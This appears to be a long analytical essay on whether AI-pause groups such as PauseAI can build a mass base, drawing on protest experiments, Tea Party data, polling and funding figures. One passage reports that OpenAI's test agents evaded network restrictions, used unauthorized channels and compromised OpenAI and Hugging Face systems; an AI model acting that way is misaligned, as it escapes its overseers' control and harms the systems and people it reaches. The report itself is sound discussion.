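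### What hidden sponsors do to trust

Edward Walker and Andrew Le ran two survey experiments for *Poisoning the Well*. Participants learned that a local advocacy organization was a front for a corporation in one experiment and for a think tank in the other. Walker and Le also varied whether the sponsor had a good reputation, a bad one or no stated reputation. In both experiments, the revelation significantly reduced trust in advocacy groups in general. Walker and Le attribute this to stigma spreading from one group to others that people put in the same category.

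If the same thing happens in the AI debate, exposing a front group would harm both whoever set it up and groups like PauseAI, which need strangers to believe that they are what they appear to be. But the participants learned of the front as an established fact, whereas most accusations of astroturfing in the AI debate are disputed and come from someone with a stake. Readers who distrust the accuser may ignore them. "Significantly" here also means only that the drop in trust is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop could still be small and fade within a week.

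A front group can influence people before anyone exposes it. DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* (2011) describes an experiment in which Charles Cho, an accounting professor, and his colleagues built fake websites about global warming and showed them to more than 200 college students. Some sites imitated corporate front groups and others imitated real grassroots groups. Students who used the front-group sites became less certain about what causes global warming, and about humans' part in it, than students who used the grassroots ones. The comparison can't show that the disguise caused this difference, because the two kinds of site also made different arguments. Students might have become just as uncertain if an oil company had made the same case under its own name.

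Two experiments on campaign advertising come closer to isolating the sponsor's effect. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, showed people a fictional attack advertisement and varied who had paid for it. The advertisement worked better when it came from an unknown group than from the rival candidate, but that advantage disappeared once viewers learned who the group's donors were. Lesenyie, in *Reading the Fine Print?*, found that voters generally treat unknown interest groups as credible, and that a name such as "Citizens for Safety" can deceive them. When participants could see that a sponsor was not credible, a significant number rejected its argument.

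These results help explain why so many groups on both sides of the AI debate have names that anyone could endorse. They give less support to the idea that members make a group more persuasive. Ridout and colleagues told some participants that the group relied on small donations and others that it had large donors, and the small-donor group gained no advantage. An organization that told viewers it had 30,000 dues payers could persuade no more of them than one with three rich backers. But the study tested a single attack advertisement from an invented group, and information about donors also tends to lose its effect once voters know a candidate's party and record.

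### Which protests impress politicians

Tilly's claim that protesters succeed by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment went untested for years, partly because few politicians agree to take part in experiments. Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested it in an experiment with 269 Belgian politicians, 65 percent of those they contacted. The participants were 251 members of the national and regional parliaments, 12 ministers and six party leaders.

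In spring 2015, interviewers visited the politicians in their offices and showed each one two fictional television reports about a march for a fairer asylum procedure. The marchers' demand stayed the same, while the researchers varied Tilly's four features and a fifth, the diversity of the crowd, which made no significant difference. The two clips each politician saw were opposites on every feature. After each clip, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much the protest interested them, how far they agreed with it and whether they would consider acting on it, for instance by asking a question in parliament.

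The table shows how much these ratings changed when a feature went from its weak to its strong version. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

| Feature | Weak version | Strong version | Importance of the issue | Agreement | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | About 500 people, fewer than expected | More than 5,000, more than expected | +0.35* | +0.28* | +0.44* |
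| Unity | Some march for asylum seekers, others for peace in Syria | One clear demand | +0.28* | +0.35* | +0.35* |
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows and arrests | Calm and peaceful | +0.03 | +0.38* | +0.12 |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second protest in ten days, another next week | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.16 |

A protest that was strong on all four features scored 6.4 for agreement, against 5.3 for one that was weak on all four. This difference is modest compared with the effect of the politicians' own views. Wouters and Walgrave estimated that the politicians most favorable to asylum seekers would rate their agreement at 8.6 and the least favorable at 2.4, a gap nearly six times as wide. The protest features seemed to affect politicians on the left and right alike. The researchers checked 48 combinations of protest feature and type of politician and found no significant difference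 in any of them.

Commitment, the quality donors find hardest to buy, had the weakest effects on politicians, and none was clearly different from zero. Unity had some of the strongest, and organizers can create it partly by printing the right banners. The commitment shown in the clips was fairly mild, however. A participant chanted into a megaphone, and another march was due the next week, but nobody went on hunger strike or lost pay. The most effective feature overall was the number of participants, and a group without members has trouble drawing a crowd on any budget.

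Every clip showed a protest, so the experiment compares good protests with bad ones and can't show what legislators would think without a protest. The politicians knew the clips were fictional, and they said only what they would consider doing. The model adds the four effects, so it doesn't test Tilly's suggestion that they multiply. Wouters and Walgrave suspect that politicians would be easier to persuade on newer issues than on asylum, where they already had firm opinions, and AI is probably one of those newer issues.

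A larger experiment in the same country found that crowd size mattered less. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, described protests to 1,003 local politicians and varied their size, how peaceful they were, and whether politicians could do anything about the demand. Peaceful protests got the most responsive reactions, while large ones mostly influenced only a party's agenda. Local politicians may care less about crowd size than national ones do. Her result is the more hopeful of the two for small protest groups, because they can be peaceful even if they can't draw a large crowd.

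The public seems to respond to slightly different things than politicians do. For *The Persuasive Power of Protest*, Wouters showed citizens clips similar to those the politicians saw, using the asylum march in Belgium and a Black Lives Matter march in the United States. In both countries, people reacted better to demonstrators who were well behaved, united and diverse. Diversity had not swayed the politicians, but a movement made up of software engineers might still want more diverse marchers to win over the public.

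### Emails from constituents

Daniel Bergan measured legislators' votes, whereas the politicians in Belgium only reported what they might do. For a field experiment published in 2009, he worked with two New Hampshire public-health coalitions campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. Their supporters emailed state legislators he had chosen at random. He compared these legislators' votes with those of the rest and found that the emails substantially increased support for the measure. In a later experiment in Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents contact randomly chosen legislators about a bill, and estimated that this raised the chance of a supportive vote by about 12 percentage points.

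These results are convincing because the legislators who got the emails were chosen at random. Lobbyists usually contact the legislators they think they can win, so an ordinary comparison would count votes that were already likely as effects of the emails. But the effect would probably be smaller than twelve points in Congress. A member of the New Hampshire House represents only about 3,300 people and may get few messages about any bill, while a member of Congress represents more than 700,000 and gets so many that staff sort them by topic.

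The people who wrote were on the coalitions' contact lists. They only needed to live in the right district and send an email when asked, and didn't have to pay dues or vote for the coalitions' officers. A list of supporters can therefore change votes, at least in a state legislature on a subject that most legislators don't feel strongly about.

### The Tea Party and the rain

The best evidence outside experiments on what crowds achieve comes from the Tea Party, the conservative movement that arose in 2009 against the Obama administration's spending. On April 15, the day American tax returns are due, it drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people to rallies in more than 500 places. Republicans won the House in a landslide the next year, but this alone is weak evidence that the rallies helped, because rallies are largest where many people already agree with them. *Do Political Protests Matter?*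 (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem by comparing places where it rained on the day of the rallies with places where it didn't.

Rain keeps people at home, but it falls without regard to their politics. It therefore does roughly what a researcher would do if they could shrink some rallies at random. The method has six steps:

1. **Record the weather.** Madestam and colleagues noted which of 2,758 counties had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day. There were 588.
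2. **Compare like with like.** A county where April is usually wet may differ politically from one in a desert. They therefore compared counties where past weather made rain about equally likely, and adjusted for region, population, income, race and earlier election results.
3. **Check the starting point.** In the 2008 elections, before the rallies, the rainy and dry counties had voted in much the same way.
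4. **Measure what rain did to attendance.** On average, 0.16 percent of a county's population turned out. Rain reduced that by 0.082 percentage points, or about half.
5. **Measure what rain did to the election.** In November 2010, the share of the whole population that voted Republican was 1.04 points lower in the rainy counties.
6. **Divide.** If rain cost 1.04 points of Republican votes by removing 0.082 points of protesters, then each missing protester cost 1.04 ÷ 0.082, or nearly 13 votes.

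By the same division, one more protester for every thousand residents raised the Republican share of the vote by nearly two percentage points.

Madestam and colleagues think the rallies had their effect by introducing people who then kept meeting, rather than by each protester personally converting 13 neighbors. A year later, the dry counties had 13 percent more local Tea Party organizers than average, and roughly twice as many people attended that year's rally as would be expected from the rainy counties. In a survey just before the 2010 election, people in dry districts were about six percentage points more likely to support the movement strongly, compared with an average of 12 percent. Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, who interviewed Tea Party activists, found that the founders of local groups had often first met at a rally.

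Members of Congress from districts with a dry rally also voted more conservatively in 2010 than comparable members from rainy ones. They scored three to four points higher on the American Conservative Union's 0-to-100 rating of their votes, or about one extra conservative vote out of the 24 that the union counted. Democrats from dry districts were nine percentage points more likely to retire.

Unlike the first five steps, step 6 assumes that rain affected the election only by keeping protesters away. Madestam and colleagues point out two ways this could be wrong. A wet rally may be dull for those who do come, so that fewer of them stay involved. Rain might also have kept journalists away, and local newspapers in rainy areas did run about one article fewer on the Tea Party that week, a drop of 20 to 25 percent. If either happened, the division attributes too much of the effect to the missing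 protesters. The result in step 5 would still hold, because it shows only that a dry afternoon in April 2009 brought in votes a year and a half later. As a check, Madestam and colleagues repeated the calculation with rainfall on other days between 1980 and 2008, and no other date produced a cumulative effect as large.

The figure of 13 votes is also imprecise, since its standard error implies a range of about four to 21. Madestam and colleagues' own national estimate, 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes, works out at about seven per protester.

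### What the Tea Party's money did

The Tea Party had rich backers, and its opponents called it astroturf. DeSmog's article linked one of its main organizations, Americans for Prosperity, to the billionaire Koch brothers. Another, FreedomWorks, was a professional advocacy group in Washington. These two and three other organizations ran the websites where some 150,000 activists, many of them leaders of local chapters, had posted profiles by 2010.

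Stan Veuger, one of Madestam's co-authors, told The Harvard Crimson (2013) that the findings showed grassroots movements could be effective and that "it doesn't have to be about SuperPACs and national politics." He is right that crowds mattered. Donors such as the Kochs had no control over the weather, so their money can't explain why the dry counties moved further than the rainy ones. The crowds were clearly not hired either, because hired people would not have come back in greater numbers a year later where the first rally had been dry.

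However, comparing rainy and dry counties cannot show what would have happened without the donors, because national organizations, websites and sympathetic television coverage reached both. Without the donors, there might have been far fewer than 500 rallies. The most reasonable conclusion is that money and people each made the other more effective. The donors supplied a name, a website and a date, and these produced a lasting local group mainly where neighbors met. The neighbors then gave money of their own. In 2010, gifts to one Tea Party political committee were about 14 percent higher where the first rally had been dry.

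AI safety donors have paid for research, lobbyists and advertising, but for very few local gatherings. Funding more of them would be cheap, as the Tea Party's donors didn't have to pay anyone to attend. The Tea Party also had advantages that are harder to copy. It began in a deep recession, and its supporters had a party to vote for. Madestam and colleagues measured its success in Republican votes, but people who want AI to slow down have no equivalent, since both parties contain politicians on each side of the question.

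### How many people want AI to slow down

A lack of public support is not what holds back efforts to slow AI. In autumn 2026, the prediction market Polymarket announced on social media that nearly 8 in 10 Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development, citing a new national poll that it did not name. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, reported that 80 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within five to ten years, and 64 percent thought the same of AI possibly threatening humanity's survival. He also reported that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk from China. Both sets of figures appeared in thezvi, the newsletter of Zvi Mowshowitz, who is himself very worried about AI.

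These questions are easy to say yes to. "Slowing or stopping" combines people who want an orderly delay with people who want a permanent ban, and the two groups might oppose each other on a bill. "Somewhat likely" that AI "could" pose a threat is hedged twice, so someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent and someone who is terrified could both reasonably choose that answer.

Better-documented polls from 2025 show how much the results depend on the question. Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults that spring whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 80 percent said yes. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 Americans that autumn about superhuman AI, 64 percent said it should never be built, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. In Britain,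 YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for ControlAI in January 2025. Eighty-seven percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent supported outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

Support falls as the demand gets stronger, but it stays above half. Two of these polls come from organizations that campaign for the answer they got, so their questions deserve careful reading. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, mainly wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so the 80 percent in their poll is harder to dismiss as advocacy.

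Shor's 64 percent figure makes it harder to argue, as Matthew Adelstein did in reply to David Sacks, that the public doesn't share donors' fear of extinction. But the polling gives Sacks little support either. Concern about jobs is still more common than concern about survival, and public attention rose most sharply after a resignation and a break-in by AI agents, which donors could not have arranged by spending on publicity.

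### How much people care

Shor also ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, and AI came 22nd, about level with crime. This is the weak point in all the polls about slowing AI, because voters can want AI to slow down and still choose a candidate for his position on prices. Politicians who know that have little reason to fear losing votes over AI.

Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district, and 80 percent of them want AI to slow down. If AI is the deciding issue for only 1 percent, that is 3,000 people. If those people are divided like everyone else, a candidate who opposes slowing AI loses 2,400 of them and wins 600, a net loss of 1,800 votes, or 0.6 percent of the total. A generous donor might make up for that. If AI were the deciding issue for 10 percent, and the share who want it to slow down were still 80 percent, the net loss would be 18,000 votes, or 6 percent,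 and few donors could make up for it outside a safe seat.

The ranking may already be out of date. Shor said AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Mowshowitz linked the rise to Jacob Coxon's resignation. He expected politics to change drastically if the issue kept gaining importance, but he doubted that hostility to AI was as strong as the polls suggested, given how little people cared about it. A rise that quick can also reverse, as public interest in nuclear weapons did twice.

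Lawmakers reacted before a mass membership had formed. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, told *New York* magazine's Intelligencer that he used to struggle for their attention. That September or soon after, he went to Washington to see one representative, and about six came through the room with questions such as "How much time do we have?" Greg Casar, co-author of the American bill to ban superintelligence, had become worried after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book and then a crisis persuaded him, without a letter-writing campaign. The representatives' interest may fade when the issue leaves the news, because none of those in the meetings had constituents who would notice if they forgot about it.

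### Whom people believe, and who would act

Few people trust the leaders of AI companies to tell them how worried to be about AI. In YouGov's British poll, only 9 percent trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when they discuss AI regulation. About 6 in 10 Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2024 that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and a similar share felt the same about the government's ability to regulate it well. By autumn 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Americans were even less keen on the heads of AI companies having power than on politicians having it.

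This distrust probably helps people who leave the companies. An engineer who resigns, as Coxon did and as Robert O'Callahan of Google later did, has given up a salary to say something his employer would rather he didn't. Tilly called this kind of sacrifice commitment, though here it comes from one person rather than a crowd. But attention also rose because of the events Coxon was talking about, so the polls can't show how much difference the messenger made. To measure that, a researcher would have to show people the same warning from an engineer, a union leader, a pastor and a chief executive, and compare their reactions.

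What the audience did next would also matter. Pollsters ask about action less often than about opinion, and people who say they would sign, call or march often don't. The Tea Party gives a rough idea of the gap between support and action. About 12 percent of Americans strongly supported it in October 2010, or some 28 million adults. Even by the higher estimate, the April 2009 rallies drew fewer than three people for every hundred of those supporters, or one in every 380 Americans. That was enough to change an election, but those people were spread across more than 500 rallies, and many of them went home with the phone number of someone who lived nearby.

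## Field reports: whether PauseAI and similar groups can supply a base

The Tea Party's first rallies produced local groups that kept meeting. PauseAI has been trying to build similar groups for AI safety since May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's open letter, published two months earlier, inspired PauseAI's name. The group wants an international treaty that would pause the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI.

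Two organizations use the name PauseAI. PauseAI Global coordinates national chapters in countries such as Britain, France and Germany. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore runs from Berkeley, has its own leaders and money and works with the other groups only informally.

Nearly all the figures for these groups' budgets, members and sign-ups come from the groups themselves, which have reason to appear large to politicians and short of money to donors. Reporters have independently estimated the size of some of the crowds.

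### PauseAI Global's money and members

PauseAI Global says it ran on less than $600,000 in its first three years. Coefficient Giving committed nearly 600 times as much to AI safety in 2025 alone. Goldman says the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, but doesn't say how much of PauseAI's income the institute provides.

By June 2026 PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries and claimed thousands of supporters, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. According to an older, undated roadmap on its website, PauseAI had more than 2,000 people on its Discord server and more than 100 volunteers.

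Far fewer people pay dues. The French chapter has more than 100 paying members, pays its own staff, and launched ten local groups between December 2025 and June 2026. PauseAI calls it the first self-sustaining chapter. But 100 members paying $60 a year would bring in only $6,000, which wouldn't pay one employee for long. Unless its dues are very high, the chapter must get most of its money from larger gifts.

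PauseAI describes its method much as Hahrie Han describes organizing, with experienced volunteers training new ones, who then start groups and train others. About 60 volunteers came to its first training conference, in London in June 2025, and about 80 from 15 countries came to the next, in Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks, some of the Brussels attendees founded PauseAI Belgium. PauseAI also admits that local groups sometimes died because one or two people got busy or moved away.

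### Who controls it

The structure PauseAI describes gives ordinary members no vote over who runs it. PauseAI has been a registered foundation since February 2024, and Dutch law defines a foundation as a body without members. Until late 2025, a leadership team of about 20 people set its direction, though different people from the team attended each meeting. A small paid executive team then took over, with Maxime Fournes as chief executive. Fournes, a former deep-learning engineer, had spent two unpaid years mostly building the French chapter. He reports to a board that includes Meindertsma, and senior volunteers can advise him through a council.

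The chapters make most of their own decisions, but each must adopt PauseAI's charter and its other founding documents, which cover its values, public positions and code of conduct. A chapter can add to these documents but can't contradict them. It uses the name under a license that PauseAI Global can revoke. In June 2026 PauseAI Global was also taking ownership of the chapters' web domains and social media channels, so a chapter that fell out with it could soon lose its name, website and followers.

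PauseAI has sensible reasons for not giving members a vote on its charter. A movement that grows quickly can become partisan, turn against technology in general or attract violent people, and in the Belgian experiment, unity was one of the things that impressed politicians most. But if the leaders dropped the demand for a pause, perhaps because a large donor disliked it, members who objected could only leave. At the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the annual conference set policy and elected the leaders. PauseAI's chapters are becoming separate legal bodies, and some may give their members a vote, as French associations usually do, but that vote would not cover the charter.

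### What it has achieved so far

PauseAI has had its most tangible results with politicians and professors. In August 2025 its British chapter published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not given the government's AI Security Institute early access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK thinks the letter contributed, but the timing is the only evidence. The German chapter got 152 professors to sign a statement on limits to AI and has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

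ControlAI has shown that a small, persistent staff can do all this without a base. When PauseAI UK began collecting those politicians' signatures, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

PauseAI argues that such briefings soon reach a limit. At its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but said she needed more public support. PauseAI has since tried to supply some through a joint campaign by twelve chapters around an AI summit in India. Supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries, using a tool that lets them send a personalized email in under a minute. Emails from constituents did change votes in New Hampshire, but an email that takes less than a minute is weak evidence that the sender will remember the subject at the next election.

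### Whether it survived October 2026

In June 2026 PauseAI said its money would run out in October. It needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team, and hoped for $1 million or more.

PauseAI did not close. Fournes was still speaking for it as chief executive in early October, and its British chapter led a march through London on the weekend of November 21. PauseAI Global had planned to stop paying for that chapter after June. The chapter costs about £100,000 a year, and by June its appeal had raised about £5,000 from individuals, so it must have found other money or relied on volunteers. The march doesn't show whether PauseAI Global won a new donor, kept an old one or cut its staff.

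### The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation

Two events in the summer of 2026 brought PauseAI volunteers much faster than its own campaigns had.

The earlier incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been running internal tests of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July the agents got around network restrictions, communicated through unauthorized channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. OpenAI later called the incident a warning about the risks of increasingly capable agents.

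On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

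Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 because he thought the world was in peril. Neither drew nearly as much attention as Coxon, whose post had more than 170 million views by the next week. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, which gives that figure, attributes part of the difference to a summer of news about AI companies losing control of their agents. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own and had then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people quickly spread his message, so the advocacy groups did help, but they had also spread earlier warnings with much less effect.

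Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of an October *Guardian* article, has the best figures on how this affected PauseAI. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, nearly 14 times the level before the summer. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week.

Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported a larger figure, tens of thousands of people signing up to the campaign within days, but gave no source. They may have joined a mailing list or signed a petition, which would make them supporters rather than members, and even the 681 had only offered to help.

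PauseAI had expected a moment like this. Its strategy borrows from the organizers Mark and Paul Engler, who argue that a crisis can bring a surge of participants, but that a movement benefits only if it already has an organization to receive them. After Coxon's post, Fournes told supporters that this was the chance they had dreamed of. But in June, when about 200 volunteers were arriving each month, PauseAI had said that was already more than it could take in. In September, more than three months' worth arrived in a week, and it probably lost many of them.

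Campaign groups with a local target also grew quickly. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity that now opposes data centers, told *The Guardian* that its supporters had increased from 400 to 4,000. Fournes has also noticed the appeal of data centers as a target, and calls them a "very physical, concrete object of protest". When the British chapter's director, Joseph Miller, handed out flyers outside Brixton station in London, people talked to him about children's minds and sloppy work in offices. Young people were more likely to mention extinction. Many of PauseAI's potential members would therefore join for reasons other than the one it was founded on.

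### Turnout in London

The British chapter has the longest record of protests. Its first, in 2023, was Miller and one other man outside Google DeepMind's office. A protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. On February 28, 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google in what PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest ever to focus on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also estimates about 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug, a new group that organized the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.

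In November, the marchers walked from the BBC to Downing Street to ask for stricter regulation. Both Yeni Şafak and Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) report "hundreds" of people but give no exact count.

The British chapter claims, in *One year of PauseAI UK*, that its protests have been doubling in size about every seven months. It imagines a march of a million people after some future AI disaster. Suppose instead that growth simply continued at that rate until 1 percent of the British population was marching:

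1. One percent of about 69 million people is 690,000.
2. That is 2,300 times the 300 who marched in February.
3. Reaching 2,300 times the size takes about 11.2 doublings, since 2 to the power of 11.2 is roughly 2,300.
4. At seven months each, 11.2 doublings take 78 months, or six and a half years.

The march would take place in August 2032. A smaller march might matter earlier. The Tea Party's 2009 rallies drew at most one American in 380, equivalent to about 180,000 people in Britain. PauseAI would reach that number in a little under five and a half years. Many of its members expect superhuman AI before either date.

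November's march is a first test of the trend. It took place almost nine months after February's, so a seven-month doubling predicts about 710 people. "Hundreds" is compatible with that and with no growth at all:

| Turnout in November | Doubling time since February | Years from February to reach 690,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | No growth | Never |
| 400 | 21 months | About 20 |
| 500 | 12 months | 11 |
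| 700 | 7 months | 6.7 |
| 900 | 5.5 months | 5.1 |

The comparison is also unfair to PauseAI because, by its own estimate, only half of February's marchers were its people, and the other half came with Pull the Plug. If November's marchers were mostly PauseAI's, the right starting point is 150. A turnout of 400 would then mean a doubling time of about six months instead of 21.

In another way the test was easy, because the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and PauseAI's largest wave of sign-ups all came between the two marches. If those volunteers had become regular marchers, November's turnout should have been well above the old trend, and reporters would probably have described a crowd far above 710 as "about a thousand". But the sign-ups were spread over 17 countries, and London's share may have been small.

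I would not put much weight on the seven-month figure, which the chapter calls very rough. Going from two people to 300 in three years or less implies faster growth, but two protesters can double their number by each inviting a friend. Growth usually slows once a movement has recruited the people who were easiest to persuade.

### Pull the Plug, Stop AI and Irreplaceable

Other groups have made different choices about money, tactics and what to ask for.

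| Group | People | Known money | Leadership | Main tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Groups in 17 countries, thousands of supporters | Under $600,000 in three years | Board and chief executive | Lawful protest, emails, lobbying |
| PauseAI US | Volunteers whom it vets | Grants, including $200,000 in 2026 | Executive director | Lawful protest, lobbying |
| Pull the Plug | About 300 members | Anonymous funder who works in AI, plus smaller sources | Two founders and a small team | Marches, disrupting industry events |
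| Stop AI | Small, mostly in San Francisco | Unclear | Five co-leaders | Protests at AI companies' offices |
| Irreplaceable | Students, through campus organizers | Donors unnamed | Strategists and paid organizers | Campus walkouts |

PauseAI US became a charity in its own right in December 2024. Elmore (2024), in *AMA*, had already asked the public for donations because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an earlier supporter, had given the group nothing in its main funding round. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) listed a grant of $200,000 for public awareness and community engagement. Both PauseAIs therefore take money from the same institute, and although they describe themselves as independent, both would be in financial trouble if it withdrew.

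According to Transformer, Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug around the end of 2025 with Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor. The group asks the government to pay for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts, and to carry out the assemblies' decisions on AI. It is more concerned with surveillance, jobs and the environment than with extinction. Pull the Plug's *About Us* calls it a grassroots movement set up by "a small group of ordinary people" and mentions funding from memberships, foundations and individual gifts. Its organizers told *The Guardian* about the backer in the AI industry but did not name the person. That is more open than a front group would be, but members still can't judge what the backer wants.

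Pull the Plug interrupts industry events, which PauseAI refuses to do. In the autumn a few members unfurled a banner at a London dinner where a senior Nvidia executive was speaking. A clip of another member's speech from a chair at an AI conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram. These actions need four or five committed people, so a group of 300 can stage plenty of them. Pull the Plug also called a national march for December 5, which needs a crowd. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered people places in climate, anti-racist, student and trade union blocs. The march would show whether the group can draw on those older movements.

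Fournes thinks disruption is "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies call their critics criminals. Stop AI split from PauseAI in 2024 over whether to use disruption. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law peacefully, and Elmore says she expelled them. Stop AI protested outside OpenAI, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. He was in jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

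People who use Reichstadter's methods make large sacrifices, which is what Tilly meant by commitment. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that on December 2 Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. In Pho's view, few AI safety advocates are open to drastic measures, given how urgent they say the danger is. This is partly a matter of judgment, since someone who expects extinction may still think a blockade would make it more likely.

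Irreplaceable's planned campus walkout on October 20 has one advantage over a march in London because students on a campus already know each other and can meet again the next week. But student groups lose many of their members to graduation every year, and the organizers' wages depend on donors whom the students don't know. If the campuses still had active groups a year after the wages stopped, that would tell us much more than the number of students who walked out.

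### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building.

Moreno-Gama had been on PauseAI's Discord server for about two years and had posted 34 messages, according to PauseAI. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, that he had never been a member, and that it condemned the attack. Elmore pointed out that the server belonged to PauseAI Global and that her group recruits its volunteers elsewhere. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When someone firmly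 said yes, he stopped posting.

In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers told the police that Stop AI's Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and is committed to nonviolence.

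Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research David Sacks used against AI safety donors, told Goldman that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody mentions violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want a pause with people who want to destroy technology, and thought that ignoring their concerns could push some toward violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly said her work gives people "something other than violence to do".

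Weiss-Blatt and Sizemore could both be right, about different people. One suspect isn't enough to show whether the groups caused more violence than they prevented. The case does show the risk of an open Discord server. Anyone could join, so its numbers grew easily, but PauseAI knew little about the people in it. When one of them became a suspect, PauseAI had to explain the difference between being on the server and being a member, which had mattered little to reporters before. Elmore says that PauseAI vets its volunteers and keeps tight control of its message. Vetting takes staff time and turns some people away, so a group that does it carefully will grow more slowly.

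### Dues or donors

A group that wanted to raise $1 million a year from dues of $60 would need about 16,700 members, since 1,000,000 ÷ 60 is 16,667. PauseAI has told donors what it would do with three different budgets:

| Yearly budget | What it would pay for | Members needed at $60 |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | The present executive team and two training conferences | 5,000 |
| $1 million | Two more regional organizers, policy and fundraising directors, money for new chapters | 16,700 |
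| $3.5 million | Five regional organizers, paid campaigns, staff in key capitals | 58,300 |

The middle figure is about 160 times the paying membership in France. It is a sixth of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's peak membership, so it isn't absurd, but the campaign reached that peak after governments had announced where the missiles would go.

Members also leave. Suppose 100 people a week keep signing up, as they did after the Hugging Face attack, and 30 percent of members drop out each year. If everyone who signed up paid dues, membership would settle at about 17,300, just enough for the $1 million budget. If one in ten paid, it would settle at about 1,700, and dues would bring in roughly $100,000 a year. The share of sign-ups who become paying members matters more here than the number of sign-ups, and it depends largely on whether somebody calls them back.

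This is the best argument that money is the bottleneck. Calling people back, training them and finding them a local group is work, and PauseAI had very few paid people to do it. Paying for more staff out of dues could take years, because staff are needed to collect the dues, and PauseAI may miss the next burst of public attention in the meantime. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. He wrote this while asking for the money, and the biggest jump in sign-ups came from news that didn't result from anyone's spending. Still, PauseAI's results on about $200,000 a year suggest that a larger grant would be a reasonable bet for a donor who wants a movement. The biggest donors haven't made one, and some had objections to protest groups that were unrelated to cost.

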